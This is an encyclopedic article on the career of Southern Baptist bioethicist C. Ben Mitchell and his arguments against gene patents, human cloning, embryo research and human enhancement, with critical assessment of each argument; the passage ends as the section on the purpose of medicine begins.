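# C. Ben Mitchell: Career and Public Views of a Southern Baptist Bioethicist

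## Education and career

C. Ben Mitchell is an American philosopher and ordained Baptist minister who works in bioethics, the study of moral questions in medicine and the life sciences. Most of his work has been for the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States. Baptist Press, the Convention's news service, called him its "leading bioethicist" when he retired from full-time work in 2020. By then he had advised the Convention's public policy agency, directed a Christian bioethics centre in Illinois and edited a bioethics journal for more than twenty years. He had also taught moral philosophy at Union University in Tennessee and served as its provost, or chief academic officer.

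Southern Baptist Convention churches govern themselves, so nobody can order a congregation to hold a particular view of cloning or embryo research. An ethicist's influence there depends on whether pastors, seminary teachers and the Convention's agencies adopt his arguments, and Mitchell has worked among all three. He told Baptist Press that nobody could speak for every Southern Baptist, though he had presented the Convention's concerns to scientific and policy bodies such as the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

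The Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission (ERLC), which handles ethics and public policy for the Southern Baptist Convention, is the most important agency in Mitchell's career. It is the only commission in the Convention's *2025 Book of Reports* (2025). Its predecessor, the Christian Life Commission (CLC), became a funded agency in 1947, and the ERLC replaced it when the Convention reorganised in the 1990s. Richard Land, who led the agency before and after the change of name, told Baptist Press that no agency had offended the majority of Southern Baptists more than the CLC. Land recalled that one of its former heads, Foy Valentine, had helped found the Religious Coalition for Abortion Rights, and that its staff had fought a proposal for an annual Sanctity of Life Sunday. Land was not a neutral source, as The Alabama Baptist described him as a conservative with close ties to the denomination's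 most conservative leaders. After the CLC hired him in 1988, he opened a Washington office and took Southern Baptist concerns to congressional hearings and television talk shows. Mitchell worked for the agency under Land, after it had turned firmly against abortion.

Mitchell refers throughout his writing to the *imago Dei*, Latin for "image of God", the teaching in Genesis that God made human beings in his image. In *Patenting Life*, a 1996 article in First Things, a journal of religion and public life, Land and Mitchell argued that human life is sacred and has a unique value that comes from the Creator, because only human beings among living things bear his image. On this view, a person's worth does not depend on health, age or intelligence. A reader who doubts Genesis has no reason to accept the premise, which Land and Mitchell described as a matter of Jewish and Christian belief about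 what human beings are.

Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to overcome basic human limits such as ageing and death. In *Enhancing 'Human Nature'*, a dissertation on the American debate, Fisher (2021) writes that the question is usually whether to use new biological powers to exceed our natural limits or to remain human as we have always been, then asks whether that is the right question. Mitchell approaches it from the *imago Dei*. At a conference in Dallas, he spoke of people who hoped to extend human life to 150, 300 or even 1,000 years. The Southern Baptist Texan's *BIOETHICS* reported his belief that ethical answers about medical treatment begin with understanding what a human being is.

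### From a Mississippi church to a philosophy doctorate

Mitchell came to bioethics through preaching. A native of Tampa, Florida, he finished high school in southern California and went to Dalton, Georgia, planning to spend one summer there before returning west to play junior-college football. In Dalton he attended a Southern Baptist church, became a Christian and stayed. He enrolled at an engineering school in Marietta. He told Baptist Press that he and his wife could not find a church there that suited them, and that he had remarked that he might have to preach the gospel himself if they were ever to hear it again.

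After a short time at Covenant College, Mitchell became pastor of a small church in Mississippi and finished his bachelor's degree at Mississippi State University. He then earned a Master of Divinity, the standard professional degree for ministers, from Southwestern Baptist Theological Seminary in Fort Worth, Texas. The Center for Bioethics and Culture's *Dr. C. Ben Mitchell 2022 Ramsey Award Winner* (2022) lists his bachelor's subject as educational psychology and dates both degrees to the 1980s.

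He then took a doctorate in philosophy at the University of Tennessee in Knoxville, concentrating in medical ethics. According to Union University's *C. Ben Mitchell*, the programme included a year-long clinical residency at the University of Tennessee Medical Center and at Vanderbilt Medical Center in Nashville, followed by a summer at the East Tennessee Mental Health Institute. Mitchell has no medical degree, so "residency" here does not have its usual meaning of a new doctor's training in a specialty. The Center for Bioethics & Human Dignity's *Meet Center Personnel*, a notice from 1999, calls his work at the two medical centres "clinical ethics rotations".

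He probably finished his doctorate in the mid-1990s. The Center for Bioethics & Human Dignity's undated *Meet Members of the Advisory Board* listed him as a doctoral candidate while he was editing the centre's journal, which had a different editor in 1994. He had the degree by February 1998, according to a biographical note in Congressional Digest, printed with Mitchell's *Human Cloning* (1998), an extract from his July 1997 testimony to a House subcommittee. He later took a course in genetics for non-scientists at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York and was twice a visiting scholar at Green College, Oxford.

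### The Convention's agency, the seminary and the centre

While still a student, Mitchell helped start a network of evangelical bioethicists. He was troubled to find many secular writers on bioethics but no evangelicals. He wrote to the theologian Carl F. H. Henry at Trinity, an evangelical school near Chicago, asking if he knew of any. Henry pointed him to Nigel Cameron, "a young Brit" who had just joined the faculty. Through Cameron, he was invited to a small meeting in Illinois on the future of Christian bioethics. There, according to the Center for Bioethics & Human Dignity's *A Tale of Two Centers*, he met the ethicist John Kilner, and the two first discussed founding a Christian centre for bioethics.

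The Center for Bioethics and Human Dignity (CBHD) grew out of such conversations. In the summer of 1993, Kilner and fourteen other leaders in the field met to assess the state of Christian bioethics in North America. Kilner became the centre's founding director, and Mitchell joined its advisory board.

His paid work at this stage was for the Convention. The 1994 masthead of Ethics & Medicine lists him as Director of Biomedical and Life Issues at the CLC in Nashville. Two years later, his byline in First Things called him the agency's consultant on the same subjects, and he kept that role after the CLC became the ERLC and after he had moved to a university. Baptist Press' *C. Ben Mitchell to join Union faculty* called him a "longtime consultant" in 2009. By 2014 he was a fellow of the ERLC's Research Institute. The connection has lasted some thirty years, and for most of that time he earned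 his living teaching elsewhere.

Mitchell began with minor teaching posts at the University of Tennessee, Carson-Newman College and Truett-McConnell College. In February 1997 Southern Baptist Theological Seminary in Louisville, Kentucky, appointed him assistant professor of Christian ethics. He stayed at the seminary for about two years and also directed its Clarence Jordan Center. The Center for Bioethics & Human Dignity's *Dignity Vol. 5, No. 1 (Spring 1999)* announced that he had joined the full-time faculty of Trinity International University in Deerfield, Illinois.

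He taught bioethics and "contemporary culture" at Trinity for a decade, rising from assistant to associate professor. He spent much of that time on policy work. He was a consultant to the Center for Genetics and Public Policy at Johns Hopkins University and a fellow of an institute on biotechnology at the Chicago-Kent law school. He was also co-director for biotechnology policy at the Council for Biotechnology Policy in Washington, and he testified on cloning before the Illinois Senate.

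In the autumn of 2006, the trustees of the Center for Bioethics & Human Dignity (CBHD) appointed Mitchell director. Kilner had stepped down the year before, and Andrew Fergusson, who led the centre for a transitional year, had just left by mutual agreement with the board. The centre's announcement, *CBHD Board of Trustees Appoints C. Ben Mitchell, Ph.D. as Center Director*, said that Mitchell would keep his professorship and his journal. He was director until 2008. The post later went to Paige Cunningham, a lawyer and former president of the anti-abortion group Americans United for Life.

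The Center for Bioethics & Human Dignity (CBHD) mainly educates people who meet bioethical questions in their work or their churches. It runs an annual conference, courses and a podcast, and publishes a periodical, *Dignitas* (formerly *Dignity*). Its staff also give interviews to the press. CBHD's *Center News* (2006) announced that the July 2007 conference, held while Mitchell was director, would try to foresee the problems that medicine and science would bring by the middle of the century. The staff wanted to do the ethical thinking before the technology arrived. Mitchell was a senior fellow of CBHD from 2011 to 2021.

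### *Ethics & Medicine*

His longest commitment was to the journal *Ethics & Medicine*, which Cameron founded in Edinburgh. The first issue appeared in 1985, soon after a British government committee recommended in the Warnock Report that research be allowed on human embryos in their first fourteen days, so the early volumes dealt mainly with the embryo. They also covered dying, AIDS and the treatment of disabled people, according to *A New Chapter for Ethics & Medicine Revisited* (Sleasman, 2021).

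The journal is peer-reviewed and openly committed to what Mitchell called "Christian Hippocratism", which joins Christian belief to the tradition of the Hippocratic oath. Doctors who take the oath swear to work for the good of the sick and to give nobody a deadly drug. In his farewell editorial, *A New Chapter for Ethics & Medicine*, Mitchell wrote that he knew of no other international journal committed to Christian Hippocratism.

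In 1994 Cameron was still the journal's editor and Mitchell was one of its review editors. Mitchell also published a short comment on genetic engineering in the journal that year. He had become editor by July 1997, when he testified to Congress, and held the post until the second issue of 2020. Michael Sleasman, a Trinity bioethicist and former managing director of CBHD, succeeded him, and Trinity took over as publisher from a small independent press.

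In his first editorial, Sleasman credits Mitchell, his predecessor, with speeding up the journal's move into biotechnology, emerging technologies and "human futures", recruiting authors from more countries, and starting regular columns on neuroethics and clinical cases. Such editorials tend to be polite, but the new columns are a matter of record. Mitchell wrote that his managing editor had tried to keep the journal on schedule, "though not always finding a cooperative editor" in Mitchell himself.

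### Union University and after

In the autumn of 2009 Mitchell moved to Union University, a Baptist institution in Jackson, Tennessee, as Graves Professor of Moral Philosophy. The ethicist David Gushee had held the chair a few years earlier.

Samuel "Dub" Oliver, Union University's new president, named Mitchell interim provost on 4 June 2014, according to the university's *C. Ben Mitchell named interim provost and vice president for academic affairs* (2014). Oliver made the appointment permanent that August, and Mitchell kept the Graves chair, according to Union's *President Oliver announces three key leadership promotions* (2014). On 1 May 2017 Mitchell told the faculty that he would step down, and on 1 July he returned to full-time teaching. He said that there had been no disagreement and that he had always meant to leave once he had helped Oliver settle in, according to the student newspaper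 Cardinal & Cream's *Mitchell resigns as Provost*. Ann Singleton filled the post until John Netland took over that October. The Center for Bioethics & Human Dignity's biography, *C. Ben Mitchell, PhD*, updated in June 2018, correctly lists the job as a past one, but his publisher Crossway's author page, *C. Ben Mitchell*, still presents him as provost.

Mitchell retired from full-time work on 31 July 2020, partly to care for his ageing father. He told Baptist Press that this care was a personal extension of the ethic he had taught, since it meant honouring human life near its end.

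Union University now calls him "semi-retired". In 2020 he sat on the National Institutes of Health's ethics panel for research using human fetal tissue. He has continued to teach bioethics as an affiliate professor at Trinity and has led doctoral seminars for Midwestern Baptist Theological Seminary in Kansas City. He published a book on digital life in 2021. He and Jason Thacker of the ERLC also became editors of a series of short ethics books, for which Mitchell was to write the volume on medicine. The Center for Bioethics and Culture noted in 2022 that he was also on the ethics committee of the general hospital in Jackson, one of the few posts in his career that brought him close to decisions about patients.

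### The "translator"

Mitchell describes his role as a "translator". He told Baptist Press that he explained large and difficult subjects, such as human genetics, to pastors and church members, serving as a bridge between scientists, ethicists and the church.

Mitchell's chapel sermon at Southern Seminary in March 1997, days after the news that scientists in Scotland had cloned a sheep, illustrates his approach to bioethics. Preaching on Psalm 139 ("you knit me together in my mother's womb"), he explained that human cells carry 23 pairs of chromosomes, with instructions written in three billion pairs of chemical units. Borrowing a geneticist's comparison, he likened the packed DNA to thirty miles of gold thread stuffed into a cherry pit. He told the congregation that Christians should celebrate genetic treatments for disease, be cautious about a technology that people will use simply because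 they can, and resist outright any attempt to reduce human beings to their genes or to choose children by their traits.

In that sermon, Mitchell argued for a religious view as well as explaining the science. His figures were textbook biology. But Baptist Press also reported his conclusion that it was "simply preposterous" to suppose that so intricate a structure had emerged from "some primordial ooze", a conclusion most biologists would reject. A listener with no training in genetics would have had trouble telling the science from the apologetics.

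With other audiences he stayed closer to policy. In April 2001 he briefed congressional staff on the mapping of the human genome, using arguments that did not require them to share his faith. SBC Life's *Surviving The Genetic Mine Field* reports that he told them years might pass between finding the gene behind a disease and finding a treatment. In the meantime, he said, genetic tests would create a new class of people, "the presymptomatic ill", who feel well but know they may become sick, and insurers and employers might turn them away. He asked for a federal law to protect genetic privacy.

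Couples regularly asked Mitchell what to do with frozen embryos left over from in-vitro fertilisation. At a Missouri Baptist conference in 2016, he gave one talk on the beginning of life and one on dying. Steinbeck (2016) reported in *Mitchell talks on life, death* that churches were often unprepared for such questions. Jess Bogle, who first met Mitchell in a discussion group at Union, recalled in Union University's *Meet Ben Mitchell* (2021) that she had known nothing about the ethics of in-vitro fertilisation until he raised the subject.

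Most of the praise for Mitchell comes from people who worked with him. David Dockery, the president who hired him at Union, said that Mitchell had led Southern Baptist thinking on these subjects "as much or more than any Southern Baptist in the past 40 years". Oliver, who made him provost, called him "a towering intellect". Union's own director of news wrote the Baptist Press article on his move there, which described him as a leading biomedical ethicist. The ERLC had used him as a consultant for years before it gave him its John Leland Religious Liberty Award in 2020. Jennifer Lahl, whose Center for Bioethics and Culture gave him its Paul Ramsey Award in 2022, had been his student and graduate assistant. Christianity Today's *Passages* (2006), a column of appointments and deaths in the main evangelical magazine, reported his move to CBHD in two sentences, without comment.

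These people knew his work well and may be right about it. The public bodies that have heard him, including the House of Representatives and the Institute of Medicine, are better evidence of his standing outside their circle. That evidence is also limited, because legislators often choose witnesses to represent a constituency, and Mitchell could represent a very large one.

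## Gene patents and human cloning

A patent lets an inventor stop other people from making, using or selling an invention for a limited time. In 1980 the US Supreme Court ruled 5–4 in *Diamond v. Chakrabarty* that scientists could patent a bacterium they had engineered to break down crude oil. The Patent Office later granted patents on engineered animals, human genes and human cell lines, which are cells that laboratories keep growing outside the body.

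On 18 May 1995 a coalition of religious leaders held a press conference in Washington to oppose such patents. In a short statement, the Joint Appeal Against Human and Animal Patenting, they declared that humans and animals are God's creations and that nobody should patent them as human inventions. Friend, in *An Introduction to Genes and Patents*, counted about 185 signers, 91 of them Roman Catholic bishops. Jewish, Muslim, Hindu and Buddhist leaders also signed. Jeremy Rifkin, a Washington lobbyist and opponent of biotechnology, had formed the coalition. It wanted Congress to immediately ban patents on any life form, according to Deseret News' *Religious coalition seeks a ban on gene patenting*.

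Land, as head of the CLC, was a leading signer. He called gene patents a "usurpation of ownership rights of the sovereign of the universe", according to the Roanoke Times' *Religious Leaders Speak Against Patenting Genes* (1995), and described the marketing of human life as "a form of genetic slavery", according to Counterbalance's *Patenting Genes*. Within weeks the Convention called for a moratorium on patenting human and animal genetic material, as BioCentury's *No aiding and abetting* (1995) noted. The legislation promised at the press conference had still not appeared in Congress a year later, according to BioCentury's *Rifkin weaves a new tangled web* (1996).

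### "Patenting Life: No"

Mitchell's contribution was the article he wrote with Land for the May 1996 issue of First Things, which printed it alongside an opposing piece. Land had told reporters that altering life forms was a revolt against God's sovereignty. The article was more careful. Land and Mitchell welcomed genetic research that might cure cystic fibrosis or breast cancer, and objected only to the patents. Their argument about human genes has five steps:

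1. Human beings alone among living things bear God's image, so human life is sacred.
2. Human beings are "pre-owned": they belong to God. Nobody may therefore buy or sell them or parts of their bodies.
3. A gene or a cell line is not a human being, but it is human, and God's image "pervades human life in all of its parts".
4. Other things being equal, a right to own one part of a human being is a right to own all the parts.
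5. That right belongs to the Creator, and no creature may take it over.

They concluded that human genetic material should not be patentable. To show that trade in such material was already conceivable, they cited Kary Mullis, a Nobel laureate who had bought the right to extract DNA from a lock of Elvis Presley's hair. Mullis planned to copy the DNA and seal it inside artificial gemstones for necklaces and earrings.

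Most of these steps are openly theological. The fourth, which looks like a general principle that an unbeliever could accept, is the weakest of the five. Somebody owned Presley's lock of hair without a claim to the rest of him. The qualifier "other things being equal" does not fix this, because people, unlike genes, can suffer and refuse. Land and Mitchell also wrote that human beings are more than the sum of their genetic code. If so, a company could hold rights over every human gene and still not own a person.

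A patent is also a narrower right than ownership. It lets the holder stop competitors from making or selling something, but it does not give the holder ownership of the genes in anyone's body.

The argument is more consistent without its fourth step. If God owns every part of a human being, and every part shares in the divine image, then no part is available for others to own. An atheist would have no reason to accept this version. Even a believer needs both premises, because Land and Mitchell held that God also owns animals but lets people own them.

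### The oncomouse

They found that permission in Genesis 1:28, and because of it they needed a different argument about animals. Their main example was Harvard's "oncomouse". The researchers Leder and Stewart had put cancer-promoting genes into mouse embryos, along with DNA from a virus that causes breast tumours in mice. The resulting mice were prone to cancer and passed this on to their young, according to Air & Space Magazine's *The First Patented Animal Is Still Leading the Way on Cancer Research*. Harvard received a patent in April 1988 and licensed it to the chemical company DuPont. By 1996 a mouse reportedly cost about fifty dollars.

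Land and Mitchell objected to the breadth of Harvard's patent, not to the university's owning mice. The patent covered any "transgenic non-human mammal" with an activated cancer gene inserted into it or an ancestor at the embryonic stage. Scientists knew of about forty such genes, so the patent covered a vast range of possible animals. Land and Mitchell borrowed a comparison from the ethicist Leon Kass, who had written that owning a mule is one thing and owning "mule" is another.

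They also doubted that Harvard had invented anything. Quoting the philosopher Ned Hettinger, they contrasted the mouse with Edison's light bulb, arguing that biotechnicians alter and manipulate living things that already exist. Finally, they complained that the Patent Office had settled a moral question before the public could discuss it.

None of these objections requires belief in God, but they do not all support the same remedy. A narrower patent, on one strain of mouse, would answer the complaint about monopoly, but Hettinger's objection would rule out even that patent. The complaint about public discussion best explains why Land and Mitchell asked only for a moratorium on animal patents, since a pause would give Congress time to debate the issue. They conceded that a moratorium on gene patents might put some treatments at risk.

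Other countries did hold versions of that debate. *Bioethics and Patent Law* (2006), published by WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, describes how patent authorities reached different conclusions about the oncomouse, including about the animal's suffering. The European Patent Office applied a utilitarian test, which weighs harms against benefits. The American patent expressly excluded humans.

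### Peters's reply

The companion article in First Things, "Patenting Life: Yes", was by Ted Peters, a Lutheran theologian in Berkeley who had led a research project on the religious questions raised by the human genome. Peters mostly attacked the 1995 appeal, arguing that its signers had confused God with nature. He wrote that Christians and Jews hold God sacred but not nature, and that God asks people to use their creativity to make the world better. He concluded that there is no theological reason to leave nature unaltered while people suffer from diseases that genetic medicine might overcome.

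That answers Land's remark about revolt but not the article, because Land and Mitchell also wanted the medicines. Peters's practical argument is more relevant to them. He argued that drug research is risky and expensive, and that patents attract the investors who pay for it. If he was right, people who wanted the cures but not the patents had to explain who else would pay for the research. Land and Mitchell asked for a "careful investigation of alternatives" but did not propose any alternatives.

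Peters added that the Patent Office did not patent things that already existed in nature, or people, because patenting people would violate the constitutional ban on slavery. He thought religious leaders should worry instead about genetic discrimination. Tests for inherited disease could make millions of people uninsurable and therefore unemployable, creating what he called a "genetic underclass".

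Mitchell shared that concern. The 1996 article had mentioned discrimination briefly, and he discussed it at much greater length when he briefed congressional staff on 6 April 2001. According to Baptist Press, he said that between 6 and 10 percent of companies had used genetic tests for employment purposes in 1997, and that only about 40 percent of states had laws protecting employees from genetic discrimination. He wanted a federal privacy law, and he wanted the country to repudiate eugenics, the attempt to improve the human stock by controlling who is born. He cited a 1993 poll in which 11 percent of parents said they would abort a child genetically predisposed to obesity. He still wanted Congress to correct the laws that allowed patents on genes and cell lines.

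### The Supreme Court's answer

The Supreme Court changed the law on gene patents twelve years later. Myriad Genetics had found the location and sequence of two genes, BRCA1 and BRCA2. Certain mutations in them raise a woman's risk of breast cancer from about 12 percent to between 50 and 80 percent. Myriad patented the isolated genes and used the patents to stop other laboratories from testing patients for the mutations. On 13 June 2013 the Court ruled unanimously against the company on its claims to the isolated genes, according to SCOTUSblog's *Association for Molecular Pathology v. Myriad Genetics, Inc*.

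Justice Clarence Thomas wrote in his opinion, reproduced by WIPO, that Myriad had made an important discovery, but that separating a gene from the surrounding material "is not an act of invention". The company could still patent complementary DNA (cDNA), a version built in the laboratory without the stretches that do not code for proteins. Thomas reasoned that the technician who makes cDNA "unquestionably creates something new".

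The ruling gave Land and Mitchell part of what they wanted, but for reasons closer to Hettinger's than to their own theology. The Court did not rely on any special status for human DNA, so its reasoning applies equally to a natural gene from a mouse. It also did not overturn *Chakrabarty*, so the ruling does not support their case against patents on engineered animals. Peters had stated the rule about nature correctly but was wrong about the practice, since the Patent Office had been granting patents on isolated human genes for years. Thomas's opinion also cites a 2004 spending law that barred the use of its funds to issue patents on claims "directed to or encompassing a human organism".

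### Cloning and the 1997 letter

In February 1997, Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, by putting the nucleus of a body cell from an adult ewe into an egg whose own nucleus they had removed. If scientists made a human embryo this way, a doctor could place it in a womb to produce a child, which is called reproductive cloning. Researchers could instead take the embryo apart for its cells. This is called research cloning, though its supporters often call it therapeutic cloning.

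Delegates to the Southern Baptist Convention's annual meeting responded that June with the *Resolution on Genetic Technology and Cloning* (1997). They recognised the importance of research into treating genetic illness and called on Congress to ban human cloning and all research on human embryos.

Mitchell's part in the House hearing of 22 July 1997 is uncertain. Congressional Digest printed a text under his name as coming from the hearing, but he was not among the five witnesses in the transcript, the House Committee on Science's *The Prohibition of Federal Government Funding of Human Cloning Research* (1997). The text opens with the novelist Aldous Huxley's remark that he had thought there was "still plenty of time". *The Brave New World of Cloning*, an essay by Albert Mohler, who was president of the seminary where Mitchell taught, opens with the same remark, and the hearing's appendix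 lists a paper with the same full title as the essay. The Digest may have credited Mitchell with Mohler's essay, so the text is poor evidence of Mitchell's own views.

The letter he faxed to the Science Committee on 28 July is better evidence. The committee was considering H.R. 922, a bill to ban federal funding for research that used body cells to produce a human embryo. Baptist Press' *ERLC cites flaws in opposing ban on federal funds for cloning* gives his three objections to the bill, which he said had holes "big enough to toss Dolly through". The bill left privately funded research alone, did not define "embryo", and let Congress revisit the question within five years.

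The bill's sponsor, Vernon Ehlers, had already told the hearing that he had introduced another bill to prohibit all cloning research, including private research, but that only the funding bill was within the committee's jurisdiction.

The definition of an embryo was harder to settle. Arthur Haney of the American Society for Reproductive Medicine wanted the law to forbid cloning only when a doctor implanted the embryo to produce a child. Mitchell wanted the law to cover embryos "from fertilization to birth". The method that produced Dolly involves no fertilization, so his wording, taken literally, would not have covered the cloned embryos he wanted to protect.

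Mitchell disagreed with other Christians about the five-year review. Hessel Bouma, a Protestant biologist, and Kevin Wildes, a Jesuit philosopher, both opposed human cloning at the hearing but accepted a later review of the law. Bouma wanted the burden of proof to fall on those seeking to lift the ban. Mitchell saw nothing to review, because he believed the moral status of unborn life would not change in five years.

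### Personhood, family and consent

At a House subcommittee hearing in March 2001, Panos Zavos, a former University of Kentucky professor, said that he and others hoped to clone a human being within two years. Mitchell submitted written testimony, according to Worthy News' *Bush, others call for cloning ban as House subcommittee holds hearing*. Baptist Press reported that in this testimony he insisted a clone would be "as much a person as any other human being", with a soul and the image of God.

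Mitchell argued that because a clone would be fully a person, equal to anyone else, nobody may make one as an "organ farm", as a substitute for a dead child or as a monument to the person copied. He based this argument on the *imago Dei*, but anyone who believes in equal human rights could agree with it. It does not rule out cloning for an infertile couple who want a child to raise and love.

His argument about the family does cover them, and it relies more on theology. Mitchell called reproduction a "covenant responsibility" granted by God and children a divine gift. He asked how far children have a right to expect a mother and a father, and noted that some gay people had endorsed cloning as a way to have families. Readers who reject his account of the family may still share his worry about parents having a child made to their specifications.

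Members of Congress had already debated that worry in 1997. Representative Lynn Rivers said that parents always form expectations from a child's looks. Ehlers replied that anyone who cloned Michael Jordan would have very different expectations and be very disappointed if they weren't met. Roscoe Bartlett said that identical twins are natural clones and that none he knew felt less a person for it. Bartlett's remark counts against Mitchell's later claim to an Illinois Senate committee that a team of Jordans would take away what is special about the one Jordan.

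Mitchell gave that testimony about two years after Dolly was announced, in support of SB 649, a state moratorium on human cloning. He based his argument on the rule that researchers may not experiment on people without their consent, which Americans had learned from scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis study, and he did not mention God. He said everyone agrees that a cloned embryo becomes a human being at some point, even if they disagree about when, and that this person will have been the subject of a dangerous experiment without agreeing to it. He added that cloning treats a person as a means to other people's ends.

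The argument is well suited to a secular legislature, but it also counts against accepted ways of having children. No child consents to being conceived, and the first children born through in-vitro fertilisation were also products of an untested technique. Haney told the 1997 hearing that 55,000 such children had since been born in the United States, to families who would have remained childless if fear had stopped the research. That leaves Mitchell's point about the danger to the child, which was serious because animal clones often had abnormalities. But this danger would justify a ban only while cloning stayed unsafe, and Mitchell wanted a permanent one.

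### The embryo

Mitchell's argument for a permanent ban on research cloning depended on the claim that embryos have full human worth. He said in Illinois that 276 sheep had died to produce Dolly, but in his 2001 testimony he called them embryos. The distinction matters because critics deny that destroying an early embryo is the same as killing the animal or person it might become.

In June 1999, Mitchell responded to reports that two American companies were trying to make cloned embryos for their stem cells, which can develop into many kinds of tissue. One of the companies, Geron, denied the report. In Baptist Press' *New report of human-cloning efforts should bring ban, SBC ethicist says*, Mitchell called the work "biotech cannibalism". He said a five-day-old embryo is a human being because every human being looks like that at that age.

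This biological argument does not depend on religious faith. It shows that an embryo is an early stage of a human life, but not that every stage has the same moral worth. Mitchell believed that every stage does because of the *imago Dei*, which he did not mention here.

Supporters of embryo research argued that an embryo in its first days is only a collection of cells, while the research might help people who are already suffering. Alison Taunton-Rigby, speaking for the biotechnology industry in 1997, said the cloning of Dolly had shown that an egg could switch back on genes that an adult cell had switched off. If scientists learned to control the process, she said, they might regenerate nerve cells after a spinal injury or pancreatic cells for people with diabetes. Some of the work had to use human cells, she argued, because they develop differently from animal cells. She supported a ban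 on creating a child by cloning.

Mitchell did not oppose growing human tissue in itself. His 1997 letter supported research that might yield tissue for burn patients, provided that nobody cloned a human being to get it. When a British panel was preparing to back research cloning, he called its promised cures "speculative science", according to Worthy News' *If British approve cloning, impact to be widespread*. That description was fair because the treatments did not yet exist, but uncertainty about results is normal in research and would not by itself justify a ban.

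Mitchell also objected on practical grounds to banning only the implantation of cloned embryos. In Baptist Press' *Ethicist urges effort to make cloning international human rights violation*, he argued that once a clinic had cloned embryos in its laboratory, any doctor could implant one in the privacy of an office, which would make such a law very hard to enforce. This argument does not depend on embryos having moral status, but it has to be weighed against the treatments that a complete ban might prevent.

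### The bills in Congress

The Science Committee approved H.R. 922 the day after Mitchell's letter, but it did not become law. In February 1998, after a Chicago scientist said he was ready to begin cloning humans, Senator Christopher Bond proposed an outright ban on doing so by the method used to create Dolly. The Congressional Record's *The Human Cloning Prohibition Act of 1998* (1998) contains his speech announcing the measure, which also failed.

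In 2001 Mitchell backed two bills, S. 790 and H.R. 1644, that would have banned cloning for both reproduction and research. The United Methodist Church's public policy board and the US Catholic Conference also supported them. At a June hearing, nearly every witness opposed reproductive cloning, and the debate was about research. Industry and Harvard Medical School representatives defended cloning embryos to seek cures, while the Bush administration supported a complete ban. Mitchell told Baptist Press that such a ban was "the only sensible and effective solution". Representative Sherrod Brown objected that banning all science related to cloning would "stifle research", according to the Women's Congressional Policy Institute's *House Subcommittee Examines Human Cloning*.

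A later version, H.R. 2505, would have added the complete ban to federal criminal law, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Report 107-170*. The House passed it that summer. Senators were evenly split on a comprehensive ban in 2002, according to Christianity Today's *Goodbye, Dolly* (2002), even though the public opposed human cloning by four to one. The Senate never passed the bill.

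## Human enhancement and transhumanism

Mitchell's case against enhancement is about altering people who are already alive, and perhaps their descendants, whereas his case against cloning was about how people come into the world. He favours therapy, which restores normal health or function, and distrusts enhancement, which raises abilities beyond that level, though he admits that the line between them is hard to draw.

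In 2004 Christianity Today ran a cover story on "techno sapiens". For *Define 'Better'*, in the same issue, Tennant interviewed Mitchell about nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) and called him ambivalent. He wanted people to use their skills and tools, including nanotechnology, to heal as Jesus had healed, but he feared a change to the species. He said that people might, for the first time, alter themselves in ways their children would inherit, so a mistake could harm the next generation.

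Some of his allies on this were not conservative Christians. He belonged to the biotechnology institute at Chicago-Kent, whose members included people from the Sierra Club and Greenpeace, as well as Judy Norsigian, co-author of the feminist health manual *Our Bodies, Ourselves*. Mitchell said that feminists saw many of the new technologies as a way for big businesses to oppress women. He called the coalition "odd but hopeful". Norsigian supported abortion rights, so the members had to agree on what to oppose despite their different reasons.

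Mitchell told Tennant that he knew of no specific biblical ban on enhancement, but he found cautions in the Bible, above all the story of the Tower of Babel, whose builders tried to usurp God's authority. He also doubted that anyone could say what a better human being is, since that would take "godlike omniscience". He argued that sharper eyesight makes people different and that improving one capacity might weaken another. People who could not get the improvements, or refused them, might become second-class citizens.

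The point about omniscience is weak, because parents who pay for music lessons don't need to be omniscient to judge that their children will benefit. The worry about second-class citizens is more serious, but Mitchell soon moved away from it. When Tennant remarked that a fallen world is already unequal, with some people shopping at Brooks Brothers and others working in sweatshops, Mitchell replied that such injustices are terrible but do not alter the species. His reply shifts the objection from inequality to heredity, so it covers only changes that pass to children.

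In 2004 Mitchell did not think all enhancement was wrong. When Tennant asked whether he would recommend nanotechnology that gave troops the best chance of survival, Mitchell first recalled Agent Orange, which American forces sprayed to strip the Vietnamese jungle and which later made their own veterans ill. He then said he would accept an enhancement if the soldier volunteered and understood the consequences, if doctors could reverse it, and if it could not pass to the next generation. A critic might still ask how freely a soldier volunteers when his superiors want him to.

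Mitchell wanted lawmakers to help the poor and the sick before anyone talked about enhancing healthy people. Tennant pointed out that the government was already spending about a billion dollars a year on nanotechnology research. Mitchell offered no quick fix beyond an informed public. He suggested that Christians might become "the new techno Amish", because the Amish accept some technologies but first consider how each would change their way of life.

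### Where therapy ends

Mitchell gave Tennant two accounts of how therapy differs from enhancement. He said healing restores the original good that God created. He also said it restores lost capacities, while enhancement improves on the species or on "the statistical norm". Glasses therefore count as healing. He compared the norm to the height of kitchen cabinets, which builders set to suit most people but lower for those who are unusually short.

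Under these accounts, a drug that stopped ageing could be either healing or enhancement. Many Christians read Genesis as teaching that death entered the world through human sin. If they are right, the drug would bring people closer to the original creation, so it would count as healing on Mitchell's theological account. By the statistical norm it would be an enhancement, because everyone ages. Vaccines would also be enhancements by that norm, because they give healthy people a resistance to disease that most would otherwise lack, yet few people object to them on that ground. The norm can also change. If most people took a drug that improved memory, anyone with today's ordinary memory would fall below average and qualify for treatment.

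The distinction between therapy and enhancement is disputed even for glasses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015) lists them with fitness routines, music lessons and meditation as things people routinely use to enhance their capacities. The President's Council on Bioethics' *Beyond Therapy* (2003), a report by advisers to George W. Bush, included a section on the distinction's limitations. Mitchell later called the distinction "notoriously vexed".

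Although the line between therapy and enhancement is blurred, setting a broken leg is clearly therapy and extending a healthy life to 300 years is clearly enhancement. But being an enhancement does not by itself make something wrong, as Mitchell's answer about soldiers illustrates, so he looked for a further reason in the purpose of medicine.

### The purpose of medicine

*Biotechnology and the Human Good* (2007) developed that reason at book length. Mitchell wrote it with the political philosopher Jean Bethke Elshtain, the theologian Scott Rae, CBHD's John Kilner and Edmund Pellegrino, a physician who then chaired the President's Council. They wrote as a group, so the arguments belong to all five.

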